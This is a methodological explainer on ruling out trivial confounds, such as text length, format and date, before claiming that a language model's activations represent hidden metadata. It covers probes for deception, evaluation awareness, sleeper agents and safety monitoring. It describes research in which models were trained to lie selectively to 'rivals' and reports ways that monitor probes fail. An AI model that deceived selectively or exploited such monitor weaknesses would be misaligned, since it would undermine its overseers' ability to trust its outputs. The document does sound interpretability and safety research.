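# How to rule out trivial confounds before claiming that a model represents hidden metadata

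## What a probe measures, and what counts as hidden metadata

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network stays fixed. When the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, researchers often conclude that the network "represents" the property. The method developed in the study of grammar, for example to test whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. More recently, researchers have used it to look for facts that nobody gave the model and that the text does not state, such as whether a document was in the training data, whether a prompt comes from a test, or whether a sentence is true.

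A probe can also succeed for trivial reasons. If all the test prompts in a dataset are multiple-choice questions and the other prompts are not, a probe for "this is a test" can succeed by detecting only the format. The format is then a confound, a property that correlates with the label in the data and could explain the probe's success. The stronger the claim researchers want to make, the more thoroughly they must rule out confounds.

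### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones, mixing in information from other tokens. An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it as $x_{i,j} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for token $j$ of input $i$, so an input of $n$ tokens gives a $d \times n$ table of numbers at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the open models that Wu and Wei (2026) probed in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, $d$ is 3,584 and there are 28 layers. A 100-token prompt therefore yields 2,800 activations, and the researcher has to decide which to use.

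Probes are commonly trained on activations at the last token because, in most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) instead probed every layer and every token position. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with nonsense aliases, fine-tuned a small model (Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers) on facts about those people in six successive batches, and tested whether probes could identify an alias's batch from the activations. As expected, the probes could not do so at positions before the alias appeared in the prompt. They did best at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question, mostly from the eighth layer up.

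### Fitting a linear probe and scoring it

Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, then add up the results and a constant to get a score $s = w \cdot h + b$. There are three usual ways to find the weights.

Logistic regression suits yes/no labels. It turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and picks the weights that make the known labels $y$ most probable, which means minimising $-\sum [y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$. Ridge regression suits numerical labels, such as dates, and minimises the squared error $\sum (y-s)^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small. Logistic probes usually include the same penalty. The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of one class, subtracts the average of the other, and uses the resulting direction as $w$. *Probing and Steering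 Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes difference-of-means probes built from activations on "testing" and "deployment" prompts.

The accuracy of these probes on the examples used to fit them means little. A linear probe with 3,584 weights and a constant can reproduce any labelling of 3,585 examples, unless the points are arranged unusually, so a perfect score on the training data may only reflect memorisation. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out data, and the choice of what to hold out matters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues split by alias, using 80% to fit the probe and 20% to test it. The model had seen the test aliases but the probe had not, so a probe that had only memorised its training aliases would have scored 50%. Their probe scored over 90% at telling the first batch from the last.

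Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the threshold, which is the score above which the probe labels an example positive, and on how common each class is. If 90% of prompts are harmless, a probe that labels every prompt harmless is 90% accurate. AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, depends on neither the threshold nor the class balance. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. For numerical labels, the usual measure is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe gets 1, always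 predicting the average gets 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

### Hidden metadata

Hidden metadata is a fact about an input, or about its history, that the input does not state. Five kinds come up again and again in the literature:

- Training order: did the model learn about this person early in fine-tuning or late?
- Training membership: was this news article among the texts the model trained on?
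- Source: does this unsigned paragraph come from an encyclopedia or a web forum?
- Being tested: is this prompt part of an evaluation, or did a real user type it?
- Truth: "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" is false, but neither sentence carries a mark to that effect. (The pair is from Wu and Wei's dataset.)

In each case the label comes from outside the text, from a training log, a dataset's name or a reference work, and such labels are rarely assigned at random. Evaluation prompts come from benchmarks and are written in their style. Articles published after a cut-off date mention people and events from after that date. The nonsense aliases in *Fresh in memory* are an unusually clean case because the experimenters controlled the labels.

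### Four claims that the word "represents" can cover

Suppose a probe for some piece of hidden metadata scores well. At least four different statements might then be true, and they rise in strength:

1. *Readable*: someone with the text alone, and no access to the model, could predict the label.
2. *Decodable*: a probe can predict the label from the model's activations.
3. *Learned*: the probe succeeds because of something the model learned in training.
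4. *Used*: the model's behaviour depends on the information.

The difference between readable and decodable is hard to define. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that a model's activations cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence itself does, because the model computes them from the sentence by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, no information is lost either. The activations and the text then contain the same amount of information about the label, and Pimentel and colleagues doubted that probing was well grounded at all.

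Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Conditional probing*. They focus on *usable* information, which is how well a limited class of predictors, such as linear ones, can predict a property from the input they are given. An encrypted document, for example, contains as much information about its topic as the plain one, but a reader without the key can't use it. Their test trains one probe on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and another on the baseline together with the activation. It then subtracts the first score from the second to measure what the activation adds.

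Training order shows why metadata should count as readable from the text only if the rule for reading it carries over to new items. Each nonsense alias belongs to one batch, so a lookup table of aliases would give the label every time, but nobody could use the text to place an alias missing from the table. The test for readability is a text-only baseline, a classifier given the same text and the same split as the probe but no access to the model. If the baseline matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of anything beyond the text. The stronger claims could still be true, since a model may well register that a prompt is a test even when the prompt also looks like one, but the score doesn't support them.

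To show that a model learned the information a probe decodes, one has to remove the training that could have taught it and check whether the probe's accuracy drops. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran their probes on a model that had never been fine-tuned, and on one that had been fine-tuned on all six batches shuffled together from the start. Accuracy was 50% in both cases, and also when they shuffled the probe's own labels. Shuffling the labels tests the probe, which also learns during its training. Control tasks with arbitrary labels measure how much it learns.

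Jin and Rinard (2024) formalize this step in *Latent Causal Probing*. They trained a model on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, showing it only the first and last positions, and probed for the positions in between. The true meaning of the commands can affect the probe's accuracy through the model's training, the probe's training, or the test. To isolate the effect of the model's training, they redefined the commands, recomputed the positions, and fit a new probe to the new labels on the same model. If the real meanings are easier to decode than the invented ones, and the invented ones are not simply harder to learn, the difference must come from what the model learned. The method requires a sensible alternative to the actual facts. Training order has one, since the batches can be swapped, but it is much less clear what the alternative would be for the truth of a sentence about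 the world.

Showing that a model uses information requires intervening on its activations by removing the information or adding to it, then checking whether the model's output changes. Even a high probe score cannot replace this test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They consider probes appropriate for establishing that information is present or for suggesting hypotheses, but not for claiming that the model relies on it. They also warn against taking a low score as proof that the information is absent.

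Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three philosophical criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. An example of misrepresentation would be a model treating a real user's request as a test and behaving accordingly. Few probing papers that use the word "represents" have shown such misrepresentation, so "decodable" would usually be the safer word.

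### A worked example

In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a model first on a company's 2015 reports, then on its 2025 reports. The team trains a probe on last-token activations to tell "old" reports from "new" ones and tests it on 2,000 held-out reports, 1,000 from each year. The probe is 95% accurate, and the team announces that the model records when it learned something.

But the company's reports have grown longer. In the test set, 950 of the 1,000 new reports are longer than 400 words, compared with only 50 of the 1,000 old ones. The rule "over 400 words means new" therefore classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 reports correctly, which is also 95%, and a text's length is easy to recover from a model that has to keep track of token positions. Testing on held-out reports did not rule out length as the explanation, because new reports are longer than old ones in both the training and test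 sets.

The team first runs the same procedure on the model as it was before fine-tuning and gets 95% again, so nothing the model learned from the reports can be responsible. It then balances the data by keeping the 50 long old reports with 50 of the long new ones, and the 50 short new reports with 50 of the short old ones. The length rule scores exactly 50% on these 200. The team balances the training reports in the same way, refits the probe, and finds that it labels 106 of the 200 correctly. That is 53%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The label was decodable because it was readable. The team has no evidence that the model learned the label, and nobody has tested whether the model uses it. If the balanced score had been 70%, the team would still have had a finding, though a smaller one than it announced.

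Real cases can look much like this. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a probe for evaluation prompts classified 94.5% of ordinary deployment prompts as evaluations after they were rewritten in benchmark format.

### From grammar to safety monitors

Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to see what the vectors contained. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name and reported that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers of a network. Dozens of studies of grammar and meaning followed, but researchers also found problems with the method. Probes could extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, expressive probes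 could memorise arbitrary labels, and models learned properties that were of no use for their task.

Belinkov's survey organized these findings, starting from the point that a probing score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. A score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, can't be judged high or low without knowing what a trivial baseline and the best possible predictor would score. Belinkov also questions whether the model uses what the probe finds, which early work had largely taken for granted. The survey treats datasets as imperfect stand-ins for the property under study, and most confounds arise from that mismatch. Belinkov asks each study to run only the controls that its claim requires.

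In 2021, a mistaken probing result mostly meant a mistaken paper about syntax. Probes are now used as safeguards in products. Wu and Wei describe them as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, and Google DeepMind has put them into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are appealing because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which computes its activations anyway. Having a second language model read every message could double that cost.

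A probe can work as a monitor without proof that the model uses the information it detects, but the link between signal and label must hold outside the probe's training data. A link that comes from a confound may not. A 2024 probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, and Barez and colleagues take roughly the view that such detection is enough, whatever the reason it works. Other probes have done worse on new data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and had to design new kinds of probe to handle them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests were tested on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, and clearly outperformed baselines that used only the words. On an independent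 set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

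## Listing the rival explanations before training a probe

As a first check, before training a probe, the researcher lists every other label that matches the target label on the training examples. In the invented example of the company reports, that list would have included "over 400 words", and the team could have balanced the reports for length before announcing anything.

If another label agrees with the target on every training example, those examples can't show which of the two a probe has picked up. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a task underspecified when several features would each give 100% accuracy on the training set. For example, if every triangle is red and every square is blue, sorting by colour and sorting by shape give the same result until a blue triangle appears.

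### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a game in which this happens to a probe for truth. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and specifies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The letters and their meanings change randomly from trial to trial.

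Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to play the game. The model earned 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. It earned 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a truthful one. After training, the model gave a false answer in every evaluation trial with a rival.

Each trial carries several labels. The table gives them for two trials that differ only in whether the user claims to be an ally or a rival:

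| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter | The letter that stands for the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer | The model's answer, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

A natural way to build a truth probe is to fit it on ally trials, where the model answers truthfully, and test it on rival trials, where it may not. But on ally trials the truth and the prescribed answer are the same list of zeros and ones, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The output letter is less of a problem, because the random codes make it disagree with the truth on about half of the ally trials.

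### Why the two scores sum to one

Let $y$ be the truth and $a$ the prescribed answer. On ally trials $a = y$, so a probe fitted to $y$ and a probe fitted to $a$ are trained on the same activations and labels. They end up with the same weights and give every trial the same score.

On rival trials $a = 1 - y$. Pick one rival trial at random with $y = 1$ and another with $y = 0$, and call their scores $s_1$ and $s_0$. With ties counting half, the AUROC for truth is:

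$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the trials with $y = 0$ are the positive ones, so the comparison runs the other way:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The two AUROCs sum to exactly one because either one score is higher or the two tie. This follows from the labels, so it holds at every layer of every model, whatever the model has learned. Jayabahu measured the sum only to check the code.

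At the final layer of the trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who had thought of only one of these labels might report either that the model had stopped representing the truth or that the probe was nearly perfect, depending on the label.

### Scores below chance

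If the activations held no trace of the truth, the AUROC would be near 0.5. The ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006, so it put almost every pair in the wrong order, which it could hardly do without information about the bit. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes a similar argument from signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from their preference for one answer. A preference shifts all cases alike and cannot reverse their order, so performance below chance must come from evidence that is ordered inversely. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Their answers often ranked the texts backwards, while probes on the same models separated the two classes well.

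Reversing the probe's sign would turn 0.006 into 0.994, but the probe still would not detect truth, because it would then rank rival trials correctly and ally trials incorrectly.

Low scores of this kind appear in the literature. Jayabahu cites averages of 0.376 and 0.374 from two groups that tested deception probes, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that earlier probes fell below chance when truth and compliance no longer coincided. Jayabahu claims only that a below-chance score does not by itself show that a model has hidden or lost the truth, not that aliasing caused the first two results.

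### Making the labels disagree

The remedy is to include training examples on which the rival labels differ. Jayabahu fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label. It scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same held-out rival trials where the ally-fitted probe had scored 0.006, so the true bit was still decodable at the final layer.

The truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "is this a rival?" reproduces that pattern, so the mixed-fitted probe needed some other feature. Its weights also pointed in a partly different direction from those of the ally-fitted probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer in four trained models. The mixed-fitted probe was therefore not a sign-reversed copy of the ally-fitted probe, which would have given a similarity of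 −1.

When two labels are perfectly aliased, a probe may follow either one, and sometimes it follows the truth. A Llama-3.1-8B model and a Mistral-7B model learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in the Gemma model, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers and inverted the ranking only in later layers, from about layer 26 of 42 in one run.

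Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) faced the same ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, so they tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the correct answers, and 0 meant perfect agreement with Bob's. The probes usually followed the correct answers in the middle layers but were less predictable in later layers.

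In Jayabahu's comparison, the mixed-fitted probe had 700 training examples and the ally-fitted one only about 350, so without a test at equal numbers we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

The more serious problem is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt rather than detecting what the model takes to be true. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to work the bit out. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. The mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is decent evidence against simple copying. However,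 this model had been instructed, not trained, to deceive. It answered rivals falsely only 54.5% of the time and got only 73.3% of ally trials right. Three attempts to train a model to deceive selectively about an inferred bit failed.

### Labels that disagree only sometimes

Most rival labels agree with the target on many examples but not all. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a small calculation to show that a high AUROC is still ambiguous in that case. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be 1 if it praises the food and 0 otherwise. A score of $T + 0.5N$ gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. It therefore has an AUROC of 1 for $T$, the same as a score of $T$ alone, although it also measures praise for the food. The two scores differ in what they measure, and this shows only when $T$ is held fixed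 and $N$ varies. Psychologists have checked their tests this way since 1959 and call it discriminant validity.

Training does not reliably remove a probe's reliance on correlated features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. They assumed that the target's own features already separate the classes perfectly, so using other features cannot improve accuracy. If a correlated feature matches the label on the examples nearest the boundary, the probe still gives it some weight because doing so widens the margin. This happens even if the feature disagrees with the label on a few examples far from the boundary.

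Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a case where it matters whether a probe detects that an answer is correct or that the model judges it to be correct, which usually go together. Lu had four models answer mathematics and film questions several times, then asked them, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help separate the two explanations. A correctness probe should score the rejected correct answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

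Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight comparisons, a wrong answer that the model endorsed was more likely than not to outscore a correct answer that it rejected, with probabilities from 0.567 to 0.874. The probes followed the model's own judgement even though the training data included both kinds of disagreement. Lu kept only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and only confident judgements, so the result does not measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

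### Refitted and frozen probes

Comparing several prompts, or several stages of a model's training, adds another rival explanation. Researchers can fit a new probe for each condition (a refitted probe) or fit one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them (a frozen probe). If refitted probes give different scores, the difference may come from the probes rather than the model.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained for the game, fourteen differently worded instructions about answering rivals. Truth probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, fitted under a fifteenth wording and then frozen, scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both had labelled every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation could not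 have revealed the problem. The activations were also identical, so the whole gap came from the choice of probe, and the low score was not evidence that the wording had removed the truth from the activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance.

A frozen probe can fail even when the information is still in the model's activations. When Jayabahu froze a probe fitted on stated bits and applied it to inferred bits, its score fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Further training of the model can have the same effect. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that frozen probes dropped to near chance within 1,500 additional training steps. A linear transformation plus a shift, fitted to the activations without any labels, restored them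 in all nine cases, because the information had moved within the activations rather than disappeared.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, saw a less clear-cut decline. At successive points in a model's training on code, they probed it for which task a prompt had assigned to which name. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe and to 0.792 with the refitted probe. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but they caution that the gap between the probes does not show how much information the model lost and how much only changed position. Both scores are worth reporting before claiming that a prompt or a round of training changed what a model represents.

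### Drawing up the table

The list of candidate labels should cover how the examples got their labels, what the prompt asks the model to do, what the model is about to output, and any visible differences in wording, format or length. The researcher then counts the examples on which each pair disagrees. For the trained Gemma model in Jayabahu's game, the approximate counts follow from the size of the training sets and the random letter codes:

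| Pair of labels | Disagreements in about 350 ally examples | Disagreements in 700 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and prescribed answer | 0 | 350 |
| Truth and actual answer | 0 or 1 | 350 |
| Truth and output letter | 175 | 350 |
| Prescribed answer and output letter | 175 | 350 |
| Prescribed answer and actual answer | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The zero in the first row shows that ally-only fitting cannot identify a truth probe. Mixed fitting does not solve the problem in the last row. This model almost always gives the prescribed answer, so its data cannot show whether the inverted probe follows the prescribed answer or the answer the model gives. Only a model that makes more mistakes could separate the two.

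Jayabahu asks for at least 25 examples on which the two labels disagree. If the labels agree on a fraction $p$ of the examples, that requires at least $25/(1-p)$ examples in total: 100 at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. At 100% agreement, no number is enough. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee a precise result, and the count has to come from the examples that the test will use. For one model, "the instruction called for a lie" and "the model lied" agreed on 98.5% of trials, and all the disagreements occurred under the honest instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the model lied on all 1,490 trials, so there were no disobedient cases to compare. Lu also had few disagreeing examples, with only 13 correct but rejected answers in one test and 4 in another, and the results of those tests were inconclusive.

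The last entry for each label is the score expected if the probe tracks that label, written down before the test. On rival trials, the AUROC for truth of the probe fitted on ally trials should be near 1 if the probe tracks the truth, near 0 if it tracks the prescribed answer, and near 0.5 if it tracks the output letter.

Jayabahu did this in a side experiment with probes for whether a prompt contained an honest or a deceptive instruction. Four of the five pairs of instructions used telltale opposites such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth avoided them. If the probes in early layers relied on those words, a probe fitted on one of the four pairs should work on the other three and fail on the fifth. At layer 8, as predicted, the average AUROC was 0.948 on the other three pairs and 0.497 on the fifth. By layer 16, probes fitted on the fifth pair worked better on the other four than probes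 fitted on those four worked on the fifth. Jayabahu reports this unpredicted result as an after-the-fact observation.

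## Checking whether the text alone gives the label away

A table of rival labels covers only the rivals the researcher has thought of. A text-only baseline can catch others, because it can use anything in the text that correlates with the label. It takes little effort, and researchers can run it before they study activations.

### Building the baseline and reading the gap

Several kinds of text features are worth trying:

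- *Bag of words*: how often each word occurs, ignoring order. This picks up differences in topic and vocabulary.
- *Dates*: the latest year that the text mentions.
- *Length and surface statistics*: the number of tokens, the average word length, and the share of digits and punctuation.
- *Rare phrases*: short strings that occur almost only in one class. These matter when two classes look alike on average but differ in a few telltale examples.
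- *A separate text encoder*: a small language model that turns each text into a vector, which can reflect its subject or the type of question it asks.
- *Predictability*: how probable the text is according to an independent language model. This helps separate text that a model has seen before from text that is simply easy to predict.

Besides the same split of the data, the baseline needs the same kind of classifier as the probe and the same method for choosing its settings. If a researcher tries 28 layers and keeps the best one, the baseline should get a choice of feature sets on the same validation data. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, fits the same ridge regression to text features and to activations, using the same cross-validation folds. (In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into parts, or folds, and scores each fold with a classifier trained on the others.)

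Even then, the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret, because a text baseline with too many features can make the probe look better even when the activations hold no trace of memorisation. Braun simulated such activations and tested whether the probe's best layer beat the text features by more than chance. The test gave a false alarm in 3% of runs with 96 text features, as many as there were numbers in each activation, and in 98.8% of runs with 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit on a few hundred examples, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the gap widened.

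Even if the comparison is sound, a positive gap between the probe and the baseline shows only that the probe beat that particular baseline, and a gap of zero doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

### Telling training data from other text by its date

Much of the evidence for this check comes from membership inference, the task of determining whether a model was trained on a given text. The methods are called attacks, and most use the model's outputs. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model gives high probability to each next token, and classifies low-loss texts as training data.

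Scoring an attack requires texts that the model was trained on (members) and texts that it was not (non-members). Few developers publish their training data, so researchers have often relied on dates. The WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The non-members can't be in the training data of a model trained between those dates, but they are also all newer than the members.

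*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests eight benchmarks with "blind" classifiers that never query a model. It reports AUROC for some benchmarks and, for others, the percentage of members a method catches while wrongly flagging 1% or 5% of non-members. Guessing would catch the same percentage of members as non-members.

| Benchmark | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Text alone |
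|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from 2023 on | Caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles from August 2023 on | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from just after the training data ends | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from March 2023 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
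| arXiv, one month against one month | Papers from March 2023, with members from February | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions translated into English | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Books added to Project Gutenberg after February 2019 | Caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, a rule that only checked whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. The 94.7% result came from a bag-of-words classifier. For the arXiv benchmark that used papers of all ages, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

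Several benchmarks were designed to prevent this. One narrowed the gap between members and non-members to a single month, but papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference with a deadline that month. LAION-MI used captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but a few of the original captions contained Cyrillic letters or non-breaking spaces, and the translated ones almost never did. In the Gutenberg benchmark, all the books dated from 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg had at some point changed the web links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html".

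Some of these wins are more convincing than others. Margins of 0.2 percentage points or 0.003 in AUROC are effectively ties. On BookMIA, the classifier may have recognised characters who appear in several books by one author. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books together in either the training or the test set, its AUROC fell to 0.803, below that of the best attack. On Gutenberg, the classifier scored 16.6% using the books' text without the formatting, also slightly below the attack. But even when the attack wins, a high score is weak evidence of memorisation if a blind classifier also scores far above chance on that benchmark. The attack may still have detected some memorisation.

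### Fairer comparisons

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran a fairer test on the Pile, a public collection of text with official training and test sets. They tried five attacks on Pythia models, which had trained only on the training set. No attack exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 in any domain except GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, the same attack on the same model scored 0.796.

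Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the near-chance results. The models train on an enormous body of text roughly once, so any one document may leave little trace. Non-members also share quotations and stock phrases with the training data, which makes them harder to distinguish from members. To test the second idea, they kept only non-members for which at most 20% of seven-word sequences occurred in the training data. On GitHub code, the best AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.908. Removing near-duplicates to clean the data can therefore add a confound, because the remaining non-members are unusual.

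These results are two years old, but the problem persists. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recently proposed benchmarks it tested. Better benchmarks have also appeared. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and text quality. On this matched data, a bag-of-words classifier averaged 0.50 across nine kinds of training data, while the best attacks averaged 0.68, with their highest scores on curated mathematics problems.

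This is better evidence of a real membership signal than any score on WikiMIA. But Shi and colleagues also discarded non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data, which resembles the filtering that inflated the scores in the earlier study. A bag-of-words classifier can't detect this selection because it has no access to the training data. Some of the 0.68 may therefore come from the filter.

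Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, kept the text constant instead. The training data for two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, is public, so Nik Khah could count how often 747 sentences from six novels appeared in each family's data. If exposure leaves a trace, a sentence should be relatively easier to predict for the family trained on it more often. When sentences were compared only within the same novel, the rank correlation for the 7-billion-parameter models was −0.084, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, and exposure explained less than 1% of the variation.

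An ordinary loss test had an AUROC of 0.83 on famous lines, compared with 0.60 on other sentences. The famous lines had a median of about 1,200 copies, but both families had been trained on them often, so Nik Khah could not separate exposure from fame. The score also depended on the non-members. It was 0.83 when they differed from the famous lines by a word or two, and 0.94 when they were newly written prose and the members were the same famous lines. There were only 12 famous lines, so these figures are rough.

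### A probe for training data

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, proposed detecting pre-training data from activations because they considered loss and generated text superficial. They did not know which texts the models had trained on, so they created their own members by fine-tuning a copy of a model on a random half of a set of texts it had not seen. They trained a linear probe on the copy's last-token activations to tell the two halves apart, then applied the probe to the original model.

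On WikiMIA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best output-based method. On ArxivMIA, the team's own benchmark of paper abstracts, the probe's AUROC was 0.603.

Because the halves were random, the probe could not learn to use dates from its training labels. But both benchmarks split their test texts by date. The direction that separates fine-tuned texts from unseen ones may also separate old texts from new ones, for example because writing about older events is more predictable to a model. The test cannot distinguish this effect from memory of particular documents.

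Liu and colleagues also ran a test without this problem, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had trained with benchmark questions deliberately mixed into its training data. The non-members came from the same benchmarks as the members, so the two groups did not differ by date. The probe's AUROC was 0.540 for medical questions that the model had seen once and 0.519 for common-sense questions that it had seen twice. With about 800 test questions per class, the standard error is roughly 0.014, so the first result may be a real but tiny signal, and the second could easily be chance.

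### Making the two sets exchangeable

Braun set out to correct this design, starting with the requirement that the two sets be exchangeable. If the model had trained on neither set, someone who saw only the text of an item should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Braun describes three ways to meet the requirement:

- *Randomised injection*: before training, divide a pool of items at random, add one half to the training data and withhold the other. Only this method guarantees exchangeability, and it requires control over the training or a developer who has already done it.
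- *A commissioned twin*: write new items to match the old ones. GSM1k, for example, is a set of 1,000 school mathematics problems written to match the GSM8K benchmark in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers. The match may be incomplete, but a text-only baseline can check it.
- *A held-out split*: compare training and validation texts from the same collection, such as the Pile. This is also approximate, because some sources change over time.

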